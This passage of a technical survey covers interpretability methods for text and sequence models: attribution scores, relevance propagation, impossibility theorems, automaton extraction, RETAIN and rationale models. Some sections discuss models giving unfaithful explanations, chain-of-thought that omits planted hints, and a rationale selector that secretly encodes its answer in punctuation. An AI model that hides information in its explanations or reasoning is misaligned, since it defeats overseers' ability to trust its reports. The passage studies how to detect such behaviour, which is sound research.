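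Each column in a table usually means something by itself, but the meaning of a word depends on its neighbours, and a single sensor reading may mean almost nothing. The New York records included free-text repair tickets, but the best models there used features that the team had constructed from the data. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks have an advantage on raw data such as text, images and sound. They maintain that interpretable neural networks can match the accuracy of black boxes on such data too, but their evidence comes from computer vision.

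One of their examples identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes, such as the typical head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the weighted similarities. Its accuracy was close to that of the networks it was derived from. However, the bird classifier is interpretable in a weaker sense than a rule list, which a person can follow from input to output. Only the classifier's final comparison and sum are readable, and ordinary neural network layers produce their inputs. The attention classifier has the same structure, though the prototype network gives more information because it shows what a highlighted region resembles. Although the prototype network is accurate, its explanation covers only part of the computation, which weakens Rudin's claim that an interpretable model's own explanation is faithful.

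The few results on sequences are mixed. Rudin cites work on medical insurance claims in which logistic regression, a simple linear method, did as well as deep networks. Lipton describes a study of clinical time series in which linear models approached the performance of recurrent networks only when they used heavily engineered features. These features no longer had an obvious meaning, so the linear models lost much of their interpretability. For text, Kitada states that transparent models usually predict less well, and Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues state that decision trees cannot compete with pre-trained language models, but neither work reports an experiment testing the trade-off. The accuracy premise is therefore well supported for tabular data but unproven for text.

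Rudin proposed two possible rules for high-stakes uses. One would forbid a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The other, weaker rule would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule makes sense even for text, because it applies whether or not an interpretable model turns out to be as accurate.

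### Design as a claim to be tested

Rudin's alternative also assumes that models designed to be interpretable give faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg replied that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted", and cited attention as a case where later work had put the claim in doubt. The claim is easy to verify for a rule list, since the explanation is the entire model. It is less clear for neural module networks, which answer a question about a passage by assembling a small program, such as one that finds some passages, filters them and returns the largest number. The program is easy to read, but each step is a neural network, and Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that there is little guarantee that the "filter" step filters anything.

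Lipton questioned whether familiar models deserve their reputation for being interpretable. A long rule list or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network. The weights of a linear model can also be misleading. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity.

Lipton also observed that people explain themselves after the fact. The process by which a doctor reaches a diagnosis may differ from the one by which she later justifies it, and nobody can inspect either process directly. Courts and hospitals still rely on human judgement, so a ban on post-hoc explanation would hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. This is a good reason not to dismiss post-hoc explanations as worthless, but it is no reason to think they are accurate. Lipton mentions admissions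 officers who disguised discriminatory decisions by citing virtues such as "leadership". He warned that developers who tune explanations to please people could end up with machines that give similarly misleading explanations.

### Three proposed alternatives

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues concluded that neither approach had been fruitful. They argued that intrinsic explanations often cover only part of a model, and that most companies lack the expertise to build intrinsically interpretable models. They also argued that researchers have repeatedly proposed post-hoc methods that others then showed to be unfaithful. Probing, for instance, tests whether a network's internal states contain linguistic information such as parts of speech, but researchers have found equally strong results for untrained networks. Mathematical results also suggest that faithful importance scores may be impossible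 to guarantee. But some of the evidence they cite shows that faithfulness varies with the model and the task, which is a reason to test each use rather than give up on every method. They accept that both approaches will keep some uses, such as post-hoc explanations that suggest hypotheses for drug researchers to check in the laboratory.

They then described three newer approaches, all of which start from an ordinary neural network and train it with explanation in mind.

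One approach is to build models whose explanations are easy to test for faithfulness. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, did this with RoBERTa, a transformer pre-trained to fill in hidden words. Hase and colleagues had earlier trained models on inputs with most tokens removed. Madsen and colleagues left half of each training batch intact and hid a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. Over 16 datasets, average performance on complete texts did not fall, although training took somewhat longer and sometimes failed to converge on two synthetic tasks.

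One study tested explanations by hiding the highest-scoring tokens in stages, recomputing the scores each time, and measuring how much further performance fell than when random tokens were hidden. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the extra fall was 51.6 points for scores from hiding one token at a time, 31.8 for integrated gradients and 12.2 for plain gradients. Much of that gap comes from whether the scores distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. Without the distinction, the first two figures drop to 16.6 and 13.7. A search for the best order in which to hide the tokens reached 56.4, but it optimised the same measure used to evaluate it. The study compared nine kinds of score, but attention was not among them.

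Their method relies on a model that already handles hidden tokens, so it can't be applied directly to the left-to-right language models behind chatbots. Madsen's doctoral thesis, *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing* (2024), made faithfulness its central question. The central idea was still in use in 2026, when *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* included training on altered inputs as a condition in its definition of faithfulness.

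Another approach is to optimise a model so that a chosen explanation method becomes faithful to it. Early versions jointly trained one network to select the important inputs and another to predict from them. The selecting network often learned to encode the answer in its selection, which is the problem Jacovi and Goldberg found with rationales. Later versions train the two networks separately or use a fixed procedure to remove unneeded inputs. By 2026 researchers were also trying to make language models' written reasoning more faithful. *CASE* (2026) hides part of the question when Llama-3.1-8B produces its final answer, so that the model has to depend more on its written reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 71.8 percent with nothing hidden. It rose with moderate hiding and dropped when the whole question was hidden, and the best compromise was to hide 60 to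 80 percent. However, greater dependence on the reasoning does not show how the model arrived at that reasoning.

The remaining approach is to have models explain themselves in words, as chatbots do. The network that makes the prediction also writes the explanation, so in principle it has access to whatever produced the answer. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues were sceptical because models learn to explain themselves from human examples. In 2024 these researchers knew of no way to make such explanations faithful.

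Since then, researchers have developed new ways to test them. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) alters a model's parameters to remove the information in one step of its written reasoning, then checks whether its answer changes. This test generally found more faithful explanations than an older one that inserts mistakes into the text. But stronger unlearning also damages the model's general abilities, so some answers may change for that reason.

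*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the unlearning test to questions that contain a planted hint. Earlier tests had treated reasoning as unfaithful if it didn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. The paper argues that such reasoning can still be faithful, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. When one model was given hints attributed to a professor, the test rated its reasoning faithful in 531 of 1,181 usable cases on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but in 34 of 233 on OpenbookQA and none of 83 on StrategyQA. These differences may partly reflect the test itself, since none of the measures that Zaman and Srivastava checked was reliable on every task.

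## Methods that explain a trained sequence model

Most post-hoc methods for text give an importance score to each token of a single input. Nearly all of these methods agree in a linear model, but they often disagree in an LSTM because they measure different things.

### Gradients: sensitivity and contribution

Let $f(x)$ be a model's score for a chosen class, before any conversion to a probability, and let $x_t$ be the embedding of token $t$. The gradient $\nabla_{x_t} f$ records how fast the score changes as each component of the embedding changes. An embedding can have hundreds of components, so researchers reduce the gradient to a single number per token, in one of two common ways:

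$$R_t = \|\nabla_{x_t} f\|^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad R_t = x_t \cdot \nabla_{x_t} f.$$

Unlike the squared length of the gradient, which is never negative, the dot product of the gradient and the input can separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. This method is called gradient times input. Bastings and Filippova describe the plain gradient as measuring sensitivity and gradient times input as measuring saliency, meaning how much an input contributes to the output.

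The function $f(a, b) = 3a + b$ outputs 2.6 at $a = 0.2$ and $b = 2$. Its gradients are 3 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so ranking by gradient puts $a$ first. Gradient times input gives 0.6 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, which puts $b$ first. Both rankings are correct because they measure different things. The gradient measures sensitivity, and a small change in $a$ moves the output three times as far as the same change in $b$. Gradient times input measures contribution, and $b$ supplies 2 of the 2.6. Sensitivity helps a reader judge whether a slight edit could flip a prediction, while contribution helps explain what produced the score.

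Both versions fail when a function saturates, which means that it stops responding to its input. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of "dull" and "tedious" in a review, and the score for the negative class cannot exceed 1:

$$f(a, b) = \min(a + b,\, 1).$$

At $a = b = 1$ the output is 1, and a small change to either word does not change it. The gradients are therefore 0, and so is gradient times input, even though the two words alone produce the score.

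In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan treated this as a defect. They required that if an input differs from a reference input in one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a non-zero score. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference input, or baseline $\bar{x}$, to the actual input:

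$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x})\big)\, d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the line in the example passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The gradient is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5 and each word scores 0.5. The scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. For a real network, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at, for example, 50 points on the line.

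### Deleting one token at a time

Leave-one-out deletion measures the effect of a token directly:

$$R_t = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus t}),$$

where $x_{\setminus t}$ is the input without token $t$. Researchers either remove the word or replace its embedding with zeros, which they call occlusion. The method needs no access to the inside of the model, but it needs one extra run per token, or about 179 runs for an average IMDb review. A gradient needs one forward and one backward pass however long the review is.

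Deletion also gives both words a score of zero in the saturated example, because either word is enough without the other. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing that word alone, but the two zeros do not imply that both words are irrelevant.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the neurons that produced it. Each layer passes on the same total, apart from small losses. In a linear layer, where $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, the rule is

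$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

A neuron that supplied a quarter of $z_j$ thus receives a quarter of the relevance $R_j$. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by values close to zero. A function that acts on one number at a time, such as tanh, passes relevance back unchanged. In the saturated example, the output's relevance of 1 passes back through the cap to the sum $a + b$ and splits evenly between $a$ and $b$.

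| Method, for $\min(a+b, 1)$ at $a = b = 1$ | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline $(0,0)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LRP | 0.5 | 0.5 |

LSTMs pose an extra difficulty for LRP because their gates multiply other quantities. LRP can handle the sum in the memory update $s_t = f_t \odot s_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$. If the old memory contributes 0.6 and the new content contributes 0.2 to a value of 0.8, three quarters of the relevance goes back to earlier steps. But each term in the sum is a product, and neither factor accounts for a definite share of that product.

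Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed a rule for such products that gives the gate nothing and the other factor, the signal, everything:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = 0, \qquad R_{\text{signal}} = R_{\text{product}}.$$

The rule treats the gate as a weight that varies between time steps. With a gate of 0.5 and a signal of 0.8, the product is 0.4. If the product's relevance is also 0.4, the rule assigns all of it to the signal. Another rule divides relevance in proportion to the two values, giving the gate about 0.15 and the signal 0.25, as if the LSTM had added them. Because the first rule assigns no relevance to gates, a word receives none for opening or closing one, although that may be how it changes the prediction.

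The same reasoning applies to the standard attention classifier, with the attention weight in place of the gate. The relevance of each hidden state is $\alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)$, the product column in the toy review's table. LRP then continues back through the BiLSTM to the embeddings, and may reassign some of the −0.15 at "film" to "dull". An attention map shows only the weights, which have no sign and apply to hidden states rather than tokens.

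### Contextual decomposition

All the scores so far belong to single tokens, but the meaning of "not bad" does not belong to either word. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, designed contextual decomposition to score any phrase in an LSTM's input. At every step it splits the hidden state into two parts,

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t,$$

where $\beta_t$ comes from the chosen phrase alone and $\gamma_t$ from everything that involves other words. If $w$ is the output layer's weight vector for a class, the phrase's score after the last step $T$ is $w \cdot \beta_T$.

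To keep the parts separate, the method has to divide the output of tanh among the terms that went into it. It does so by adding the terms in every possible order and averaging the change that each one makes. With two terms,

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big].$$

For $y_1 = 2$ and $y_2 = -1$, the shares are 1.24 and −0.48, which add up to $\tanh(1) = 0.76$. The same method splits the gates into shares. Multiplying a gate by a signal then gives a sum of smaller products. Those that involve only the phrase (along with some constant terms) go into $\beta_t$, and those that mix the phrase with other words go into $\gamma_t$.

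Murdoch and colleagues compared contextual decomposition with four other methods on restaurant and film reviews. In "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the other methods rated "favorite" neutral or negative. They also collected film reviews in which a long phrase had the opposite sentiment to the whole. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87 percent of the positive phrases. A statistic from 0 to 1 measured how far the scores of positive and negative phrases separated. It was 0.74 for contextual decomposition, 0.61 for gradient times input, 0.58 for deletion and 0.33 for integrated gradients.

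These tests reward a method for recovering the sentiment that a phrase has on its own, which is not the same as the phrase's effect on the prediction. In "used to be my favorite", the strongly positive last word may be what makes the whole phrase so negative, and a negative score for "favorite" would then be right. Murdoch and colleagues also compared word scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression. On film reviews, the correlation was 0.76 for their method and 0.72 for integrated gradients. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, objected that the regression ignores word order, so word scores for an LSTM that uses word order need not match its coefficients. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) adds that the split is only an approximation, because contributions interact in nonlinear ways.

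### Tests on recurrent networks

Arras and colleagues began with a task for which they knew the correct explanation. Each input was a sequence of number pairs, with the two relevant numbers at positions $a$ and $b$ and distractors at the rest. They trained 50 LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add the two numbers, and another 50 to subtract the second from the first. A good explanation should give all the importance to those two positions. For subtraction, its scores should also have a correlation of 1 with the number at $a$ and −1 with the number at $b$.

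Most of the methods were almost perfect on addition, with correlations above 0.999 for gradient times input, occlusion, contextual decomposition and LRP with the signal-takes-all rule. They differed more on subtraction, where the network has to store which number came first. The last column below comes from a more realistic test, in which Arras and colleagues removed up to three of the highest-scoring words from sentences whose sentiment a BiLSTM had classified correctly. They scaled the results so that 0 is the accuracy lost when words are removed at random and 100 is the accuracy lost when a probability-based form of occlusion chooses the words.

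| Method | Subtraction: correlation at $a$ | Correlation at $b$ | Importance on $a$ and $b$ | Word removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98% | 66 |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25% | 96 |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49% | 92 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99% | 97 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15% | 15 |

Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion failed at subtraction because the networks' training data contained no sequences with only one relevant number, another case of the unfamiliar-input problem. Occlusion's high score for word removal is expected because occlusion measures nearly the same thing as the test. LRP was the only method that did well on both tasks, and it did so only with the right rule for gates. Some of the same researchers had invented that rule, so an independent check matters.

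In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) introduced two tests of explanation methods. For the first, they shuffled sentences from different documents, joined them ten at a time and had a network classify the result. If the network classified the mixture as electronics, the word that the explanation method scored highest should come from an electronics post. The second test used networks that predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. The highest-scoring word should then be the verb's subject, which can be far from the verb, as "link" is in "the link provided by the editor above". Neither test needs human annotators or damages the text.

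The paper's own method, LIMSSE, adapts LIME to text by running the model on 3,000 random snippets of one to six words and fitting a linear model to the outputs. The table gives the share of LSTM predictions for which each method's top word was right. The verb column covers only correct predictions.

| Method | Yelp reviews | Newsgroup posts | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
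| Gradient length | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Gradient times input | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Occlusion, one word | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

LIMSSE scored highest on the mixed documents but did barely better on verbs than always choosing the word just before the verb, which scored 0.66, because a snippet of six words cannot reveal a dependency that spans ten. When Poerner and colleagues used occlusion to blank out seven neighbouring words at a time, its score on Yelp rose from 0.74 to 0.93, presumably because reviews repeat themselves, but its score on verbs fell from 0.86 to 0.63. The best method therefore depends on how far apart the relevant words are, and LRP came closest to doing well on every task.

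The right answers in these tests are approximate. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history", "few" is a reasonable clue to a plural verb even though it is not the subject. Poerner and colleagues accept that this affects absolute scores but argue that comparisons between methods are still valid. The tests also check only the top word, so a method could pass while ranking all the other words badly.

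The treatment of gates explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Poerner and colleagues mention a word-deletion experiment by Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues in which LRP did worse on a sentiment LSTM than occlusion and gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues used ordinary gradients to pass relevance through products, and Arras and colleagues object that the total relevance then changes from layer to layer. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by Ancona and colleagues, proved conditions under which several such methods coincide. LRP equals gradient times input exactly if $\epsilon$ is zero and the only nonlinearities are max pooling and ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, but LSTMs do not meet that condition.

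### Transformers and state-space models

Transformers have no LSTM gates, but LRP needs rules for their attention and normalisation layers. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions applied LRP's rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks between them. Achtibat and colleagues introduced a more efficient version, AttnLRP, in 2024. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as a variant of gradient times input,

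$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x f,$$

in which $\widetilde{\nabla}$ is a gradient computed with modified rules at the nonlinearities and at the attention and normalisation layers. One backward pass is enough, which matters for a large model and a long text, since deletion would need a separate run for every token. The 2026 paper uses the scores on transformers that forecast time series, averaging their absolute values over many inputs to estimate how much each input variable matters in general.

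State-space models such as Mamba are a newer alternative to transformers and resemble recurrent networks. Mamba's core computes

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t,$$

where $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$ themselves depend on the input. Each product therefore has a factor that behaves like a gate, and the question of how to divide relevance between the factors returns. *MambaLRP* (2024) adapts relevance propagation to this architecture.

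Methods that work well on LSTMs may not work well on language models. In Huang and Chan's tests, for example, some established methods did no better than random scores on comprehensiveness. Relevance scores and deletion results can also disagree in transformers, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) discusses.

Relevance propagation is now also used in tools that explain a model's internal states instead of its input tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which reads out the concepts that a language model represents at its intermediate layers. The lens uses LRP in its backward passes, and in their evaluations it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses. One of those already used LRP, so the improvement over that lens must come from other changes, chiefly the removal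 of noisy gradients. Ayonrinde and Lindsey present the work as preliminary.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully explaining the mechanisms of neural networks towards research that can help safety work within about 18 months. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that translates a model's internal activations into text, although the tool's training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations.

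### Baselines and impossibility theorems

Integrated gradients avoids saturation, but its scores depend on the choice of baseline. In the example of "dull" and "tedious", a baseline of $(1, 0)$, with "dull" already present, gives both words a score of 0 instead of 0.5. A black image is a plausible way to represent "nothing" in image models, but text has no obvious equivalent. Poerner and colleagues used embeddings of zeros. Murdoch and colleagues experimented at length and consulted the method's inventors before choosing a row of full stops, and they also had to rescale the scores for each review. Even then, numerical problems made the scores unusable for about 6 percent of their Yelp samples.

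Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a poor choice of baseline is not the only source of the problem. Their theorems cover every method that is both complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output (or its average, if there are several baselines). Linearity means that if a model only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

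A feature can get the same score in two models that respond to it in opposite ways near the input. For example, suppose two models each have a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first model is $f(x) = x$. The second rises steeply from 0 at the baseline to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness requires both scores to be 1. But near the input, raising the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, and a user who sees only the score cannot tell which model it came from.

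The general theorem extends this to many features and to any two kinds of local behaviour that a user might want to tell apart. Suppose the user bases a test on the scores. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct verdict over all models of one kind, and its sensitivity is the same for the other kind. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, so no such test can beat guessing in the worst case.

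The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, with some of the baseline lying outside the range in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks with ReLU units meet this second condition. Linear models do not, and their scores are reliable.

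A worst case over all possible networks might never arise in training, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of several tabular and image datasets. They used attribution methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output depended on the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing on both questions. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular datasets, but not on images.

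None of the datasets was text, and the theorem addresses a question that is a poor fit for text, since few people want to know what would happen if the embedding of "dull" moved slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues state that a similar proof works for discrete inputs with more than a few values, which would cover swapping one word for another. The theorem does not affect the completeness claim itself, which is about the total difference from the baseline, and it does not apply to plain gradients or to deletion. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient correctly identifies whether a model responds to a small enough change. For larger changes, they recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model repeatedly to find out; deletion is the simplest way to do this.

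*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, with a proof checked in the programming language Lean. If features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair) at once. Suppose "dull" and "tedious" usually occur in the same film reviews. One training run may produce a model that relies more on "dull", and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies more on "tedious". A complete ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it isn't stable. This is a serious problem for anyone using a model's importance scores to learn about film reviews. It matters less for explaining one particular trained model, which doesn't require stability across training runs.

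### Extracting an automaton from the whole network

Importance scores explain one prediction at a time. For some recurrent networks, researchers can instead extract a finite automaton that describes the whole model. A finite automaton has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. Some states accept the input and the others reject it. For example, an automaton with two states can accept exactly the strings that contain an even number of 1s. A person can trace a small automaton by hand, which makes it simulatable in Lipton's sense.

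Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used L*, a learning algorithm from the 1980s that builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. The first is whether a given string belongs to the language, which can be answered by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string, which is probably intractable to answer exactly.

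Weiss and colleagues approximated the answer with a second automaton, which they built by dividing the network's hidden-state space into regions and treating each region as one state. They compared it with the proposed automaton until the two disagreed about a string, then ran that string through the network. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L* used the string to correct it. If the regions were too coarse, the program split one of them and resumed the comparison. The process ended when the two automata agreed or time ran out, so it does not guarantee that the final automaton matches the network perfectly.

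On networks trained to recognise randomly generated languages, the method recovered exactly the intended language in 36 of 54 cases, with a limit of 30 seconds per case. An older method, which split the range of every hidden-state dimension in half, often produced more than 60,000 states and did not finish in 1,000 seconds.

The search also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it scored 100 percent on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. An importance map for a correctly classified address would be unlikely to reveal this error, because it describes only that address.

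The same network also shows a limit of the approach. After 178 seconds, L* produced a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training examples was close to chance, and the next refinement timed out. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned. Their largest alphabet had 38 symbols. Because L* has to check every symbol in every state, a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words would require far more work, even for a network with simple behaviour.

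## Sequence models designed to be interpretable

An LSTM is hard to explain after training because its hidden states mix information from many tokens and its gates multiply that information at every step. Some researchers have designed models that avoid part of this difficulty, with guarantees that differ in strength. One design gives each input's exact contribution once the attention weights are known. Another shows only a small part of the text to the component that makes the prediction. A third gives exact contributions without holding anything fixed. Recent language models use versions of the same ideas.

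### RETAIN: a simple encoder with recurrent attention

The standard attention classifier has a recurrent encoder and a simple attention layer. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) reverses this arrangement for medical records. Its input is a sequence of visits, each represented by a vector $x_j$ with a 1 for every diagnosis, medication or procedure code recorded that day and a 0 for every other code. A linear embedding turns each $x_j$ into a shorter vector, $v_j = W_{emb}\, x_j$, which contains no information from any other visit.

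Two recurrent networks then read the visits from the latest to the earliest. Their states, $g_j$ and $h_j$, determine two kinds of weight:

$$\alpha_j = \text{softmax}_j(w_\alpha^\top g_j + b_\alpha), \qquad \beta_j = \tanh(W_\beta h_j + b_\beta).$$

The number $\alpha_j$ weights the whole visit. The vector $\beta_j$ has one entry between −1 and 1 for each component of $v_j$, so it can shrink a component or reverse its sign. To predict a single disease, the model computes

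$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot c + b), \qquad c = \sum_j \alpha_j \, \beta_j \odot v_j.$$

Let $u_k$ be the column of $W_{emb}$ that belongs to code $k$. Since $v_j = \sum_k x_{j,k}\, u_k$, the score inside the logistic function splits into one term per code per visit:

$$w \cdot c + b = b + \sum_j \sum_k \omega_{j,k}, \qquad \omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j \; w \cdot (\beta_j \odot u_k)\; x_{j,k}.$$

The term $\omega_{j,k}$ is the contribution of code $k$ at visit $j$. Suppose a visit has $\alpha_j = 0.5$ and $\beta_j = (0.8, -0.4)$, and $w = (2, 2)$. If the visit includes a code for heart valve disease with embedding $(1, 0)$ and one for an anticoagulant with embedding $(0, 1)$, their contributions are $0.5 \times 2 \times 0.8 = 0.8$ and $0.5 \times 2 \times (-0.4) = -0.4$. The attention weight of 0.5 applies to the whole visit, so it does not show which code mattered or that the two codes had opposite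 effects. The visits in Choi and colleagues' data had about three codes on average and as many as 62.

The networks read backwards partly to imitate doctors, who tend to start with recent visits. Reading backwards also lets a visit's raw score depend on later visits, whereas a network reading forwards would produce the same state for the first visit whatever followed it. The order may matter less for other tasks, since *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (2020) adapted RETAIN to forecast blood glucose and found no benefit from reading backwards.

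RETAIN predicted heart failure about as accurately as an ordinary recurrent network. Choi and colleagues tested both on records of 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who did not. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a random patient from the first group a higher score than one from the second. The AUC was 0.871 for both RETAIN and the ordinary network, 0.862 for a recurrent network with standard attention and 0.790 for logistic regression, with standard deviations of about 0.01. But RETAIN needed about 30 passes through the training data, compared with 10 for the ordinary network.

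The recurrent networks that compute $\alpha$ and $\beta$ remain opaque, and they strongly influence the predictions. When Choi and colleagues reversed the order of one patient's visits, the predicted risk fell from 24.7 to 9.0 percent. The embeddings contain no information about order, so the whole difference must come from the weights.

The formula for contributions also treats the weights as fixed, although adding or removing a code changes them. When Choi and colleagues added two heart medications to a patient's record, the predicted risk fell from 24.7 to 21.7 percent. The medications had negative contributions, but they also reduced the positive contributions of heart valve disease and an irregular heartbeat at the last visit. The medications' own contributions therefore omit part of their effect. This patient was Choi and colleagues' only evidence for interpretability. The model gave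 little importance to old skin complaints and much to recent heart problems, which makes the explanation plausible, but they did not test whether the contributions predict what happens when codes are removed.

### Selecting a rationale and predicting from it alone

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei et al., 2016) describes a model with two networks. The selector chooses part of the text as a rationale, and the predictor classifies the text from that rationale alone. The rationale must be short and sufficient for the prediction.

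Let $z_t$ be 1 if the selector keeps token $t$ and 0 if it drops it. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{sel}(x)} \Big[ \text{Loss}\big(\text{pred}(z \odot x),\, y\big) + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}| \Big].$$

The term with $\lambda_1$ penalises long rationales, and the term with $\lambda_2$ penalises scattered ones. Selecting two neighbouring words in the middle of a review adds $2\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$ to the loss, because $z$ switches on once and off once, while selecting two separate words adds $2\lambda_1 + 4\lambda_2$. The selector learns from the predictor's errors, so nobody has to mark the right words in advance.

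The expectation is over every possible selection. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, which gives $2^{179}$ possible selections, or about $10^{54}$, so Lei and colleagues sampled selections and adjusted the selector to make the successful ones more likely. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) notes that this method can give very noisy estimates. Bastings and colleagues, in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019), replaced it with a distribution that produces exact zeros and ones but still lets a gradient reach the selector. Their objective also lets the developer specify how much text to select. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) describes other methods that avoid random sampling altogether.

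According to *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), Lei and colleagues' models performed about as well as models given the full text, usually while selecting no more than 30 percent of it, and Bastings and colleagues improved on their performance. However, these models are harder to train than an ordinary classifier. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists as a drawback the difficulty of training two networks at once with only the final label as a guide.

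The predictor cannot receive a word that the selector drops, but that word can still affect the prediction because the selector receives the whole text. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation a Trojan if it carries information in a way its readers would not expect. For example, a selector could pass on a comma for every review it classified as negative and a full stop for every review it classified as positive. The predictor would only have to learn what the two marks stood for. The training objective favours this code because it penalises one punctuation mark less than a phrase such as "dull and badly acted".

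The position tests described earlier were one way to look for such codes. On AG News, a set of news articles in four topics, the positions of the selected words alone predicted a model's decision 41 percent of the time for Lei and colleagues' method and 42 percent for Bastings and colleagues', compared with 25 percent by chance. Jacovi and Goldberg also tried counts of punctuation marks, capital letters and words in the selected text. These counts predicted the two models' decisions 47 and 48 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the same counts from the full articles. Neither result shows that a predictor used a code, since the useful words may fall in different places in different kinds of article.

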